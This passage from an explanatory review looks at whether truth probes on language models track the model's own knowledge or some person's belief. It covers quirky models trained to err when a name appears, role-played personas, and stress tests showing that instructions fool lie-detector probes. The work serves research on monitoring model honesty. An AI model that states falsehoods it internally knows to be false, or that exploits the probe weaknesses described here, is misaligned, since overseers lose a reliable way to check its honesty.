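This matters for weak supervision because a partisan rater's labels would also follow political leaning. A method that confuses leaning with truth could reproduce the rater's errors without using any of their labels. However, leaning is a property of the claim, so the method can find it without representing anyone's belief. An 8-billion-parameter model may also contain little information about whether these claims are true, in which case the signal for truth would be weaker than almost any other.

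The exception was ensembling, which combines the scores of many PCA directions instead of using only the most prominent one. This should help whenever truth is present but not dominant. Some ensembles gave more weight to directions that worked well on the easy number task. Others weighted all directions equally, but reversed any that disagreed with the ensemble so far on at least half of the examples. Ensembling made the methods more robust to some distractions, but no version worked reliably on every distraction. Canavan and colleagues also tried the technique from *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), which groups similar activations and normalises each group separately. This technique did not noticeably improve accuracy when the prompt mentioned the professor.

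### Errors tied to a name

When a method follows the professor, it is unclear whether the model still represents the right answer. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models in which they could check this. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make a systematic error when it mentioned Bob. In the addition task, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. They trained eight base models, with up to 12 billion parameters, on 12 such tasks.

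A probe's AUROC is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). A probe trained on correct answers had an AUROC of 0.862 on Bob's prompts, almost the same as its 0.867 on Alice's, so the models still represented the right answers even where they gave wrong ones.

The more practical test trained the probe with correct answers to Alice's easy questions only, then applied it to Bob's hard ones. The model's answers to the training questions were always correct, so the labels could not determine whether the probe would learn the truth or the model's answer. The vault's designers would face the same problem. A probe that had learned Bob's errors scored 0.53, and the ceiling was 0.87. The best probe scored 0.79, recovering about 75% of that gap. When the questions were no harder than those in training, the best probe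 recovered 89%.

Probes on the middle layers mostly tracked the truth, whatever the model went on to answer, but probes on later layers sometimes tracked the model's answer instead.

Probes trained without labels did worse, especially when their training data included Bob's prompts.

| Method | Share of the gap recovered, trained on Alice's easy questions | Share recovered, trained on all questions |
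|---|---|---|
| Best probe with labels | 75% | Not applicable |
| CCS | 54% | 15% |
| Method based on PCA | 54% | 36% |

This is discouraging, because the main attraction of these methods is that they can train on questions nobody can label. They worked best on the easy questions, which people could have labeled anyway. But Mallen and colleagues found that these probes seldom switched to Bob's answers, and they blame the poor results mainly on weak performance to begin with.

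The results with labels are good evidence that a model can give a particular person's wrong answers and still represent the right ones. But this setup made that outcome more likely, because every model also trained on Alice's correct answers and needed the knowledge to produce them. If all the raters share an error, their labels include no correct answers to the questions it affects. The models could also use the name in the prompt to tell when to make the error, whereas a human simulator would have to make it without a cue.

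### Probes and personas

More recent studies test whether probes follow the beliefs of a character that the model is playing. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B and a smaller model play historical figures such as Darwin. They used truth probes to score false statements that the figure would have believed, such as that light travels through an ether, and false statements that the figure would have rejected. Role-play changed what the models said, but moved the scores of false statements only slightly towards those of true ones. Among the false statements, those the figure would have believed scored as somewhat less false than the others.

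Some kinds of training had larger effects. On a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1, training the larger model on a character's answers raised the scores of falsehoods the character believed by 0.05. A more thorough method, which also trained the model to prefer in-character replies and describe itself as the character, raised them by 0.12. Training that made the model broadly misaligned raised the scores of false claims about historical atrocities by 0.28. If training on raters' errors changed a model this much, a truth probe might no longer reveal those errors. Sturgeon and colleagues did not train on raters' labels, so their results show only that such changes are possible.

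Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, separated two explanations that role-play usually combines. A model playing a flat-earther is given both a character with a false belief and an instruction to speak as that character would. In one test, the prompt said that a character privately held a false belief but might not express it. In another, only the false answer followed a formatting instruction, and no belief was involved. The table gives the AUROC for five of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B. A score below 0.5 means that the probe tended to rank false answers above true ones.

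| Probe | Model plays a false persona, both answers tested | Character privately holds a false belief | False answer follows an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on true and false facts in chat form | 0.885 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Trained on role-played honesty and deception | 0.819 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Trained on replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.328 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Trained on replies that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.901 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
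| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

A character's private belief misled some of the probes but hardly affected others. The instruction misled all four older probes in the table. So a probe that accepts a persona's falsehoods may be responding to the model's compliance with an instruction rather than to the persona's belief. This is another reason for caution about the cases of Alice and the professor, since a probe that agrees with a person in the prompt may not be tracking what that person believes.

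The new probe was also trained on examples in which the prompt ordered the model to give a wrong answer, so a truthful answer meant disobeying the prompt. Sycophancy research could contribute similar examples in which the prompt attributes a false belief to the user. This remedy requires facts that people already know, and it works only against distractions that somebody has thought to include. In Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all the tests for specific distractions but only 0.171 on the persona test, and von Klinski and colleagues conclude that other distractions probably remain to be found.

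### Beliefs outside the prompt

In nearly all of these experiments, the prompt supplies the person's name, opinion or character. Farquhar and colleagues expect models to represent many other people's beliefs too, because knowing what different political groups, cultures and superstitious people believe helps a model predict internet text. They also consider the more hopeful reply that only a few features resemble truth, so researchers could list them all and pick out the model's own knowledge.

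Confidence may be an unreliable way to choose from such a list. We would expect people to be unsure about questions beyond human ability, while a more capable model might know the answer, but the viewer of the vault's faked footage is confident and wrong. The methods are also poor at recognising questions that have no definite answer. When Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political value judgments, every method that had no labels for that mixture was about as confident on the political statements as on the maths, even with Llama 3.1 70B.

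Farquhar and colleagues came closer to testing unstated beliefs with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The ordinary prompt mentioned nobody's opinion, and methods that use no labels did poorly on Chinchilla. They improved when the prompt asked for literal answers free of common myths. This fits the idea that the popular answer is more prominent than the true one until the prompt points out the difference. But the result does not show that the probes selected the popular answers, because they would also do badly if neither answer were prominent. The effects were also less consistent in the other models.

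It is also unclear how far this applies to training. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes unsupervised elicitation as a special case of weak-to-strong generalisation that ignores the weak labels. Its method searches for a logically consistent set of labels in which the model can predict each label from the others, then fine-tunes the model on them. The paper reports results that match or exceed those of human supervision, but a coherent set of misconceptions might also meet both criteria. Canavan and colleagues did not test fine-tuning or weak-to-strong methods, although they note that the confidence loss used in weak-to-strong training resembles the techniques they did test.

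To test directly for the influence of unstated beliefs, researchers could collect questions that a model answers correctly but most people get wrong, and train a probe on them without labels, using prompts that don't mention anyone. They would then compare how often the probe chose the popular wrong answer with how often it chose an equally plausible wrong answer that few people believe. If it chose the popular answer more often, that would be evidence that a probe can find what people believe instead of what is true, even when the prompt states no belief.
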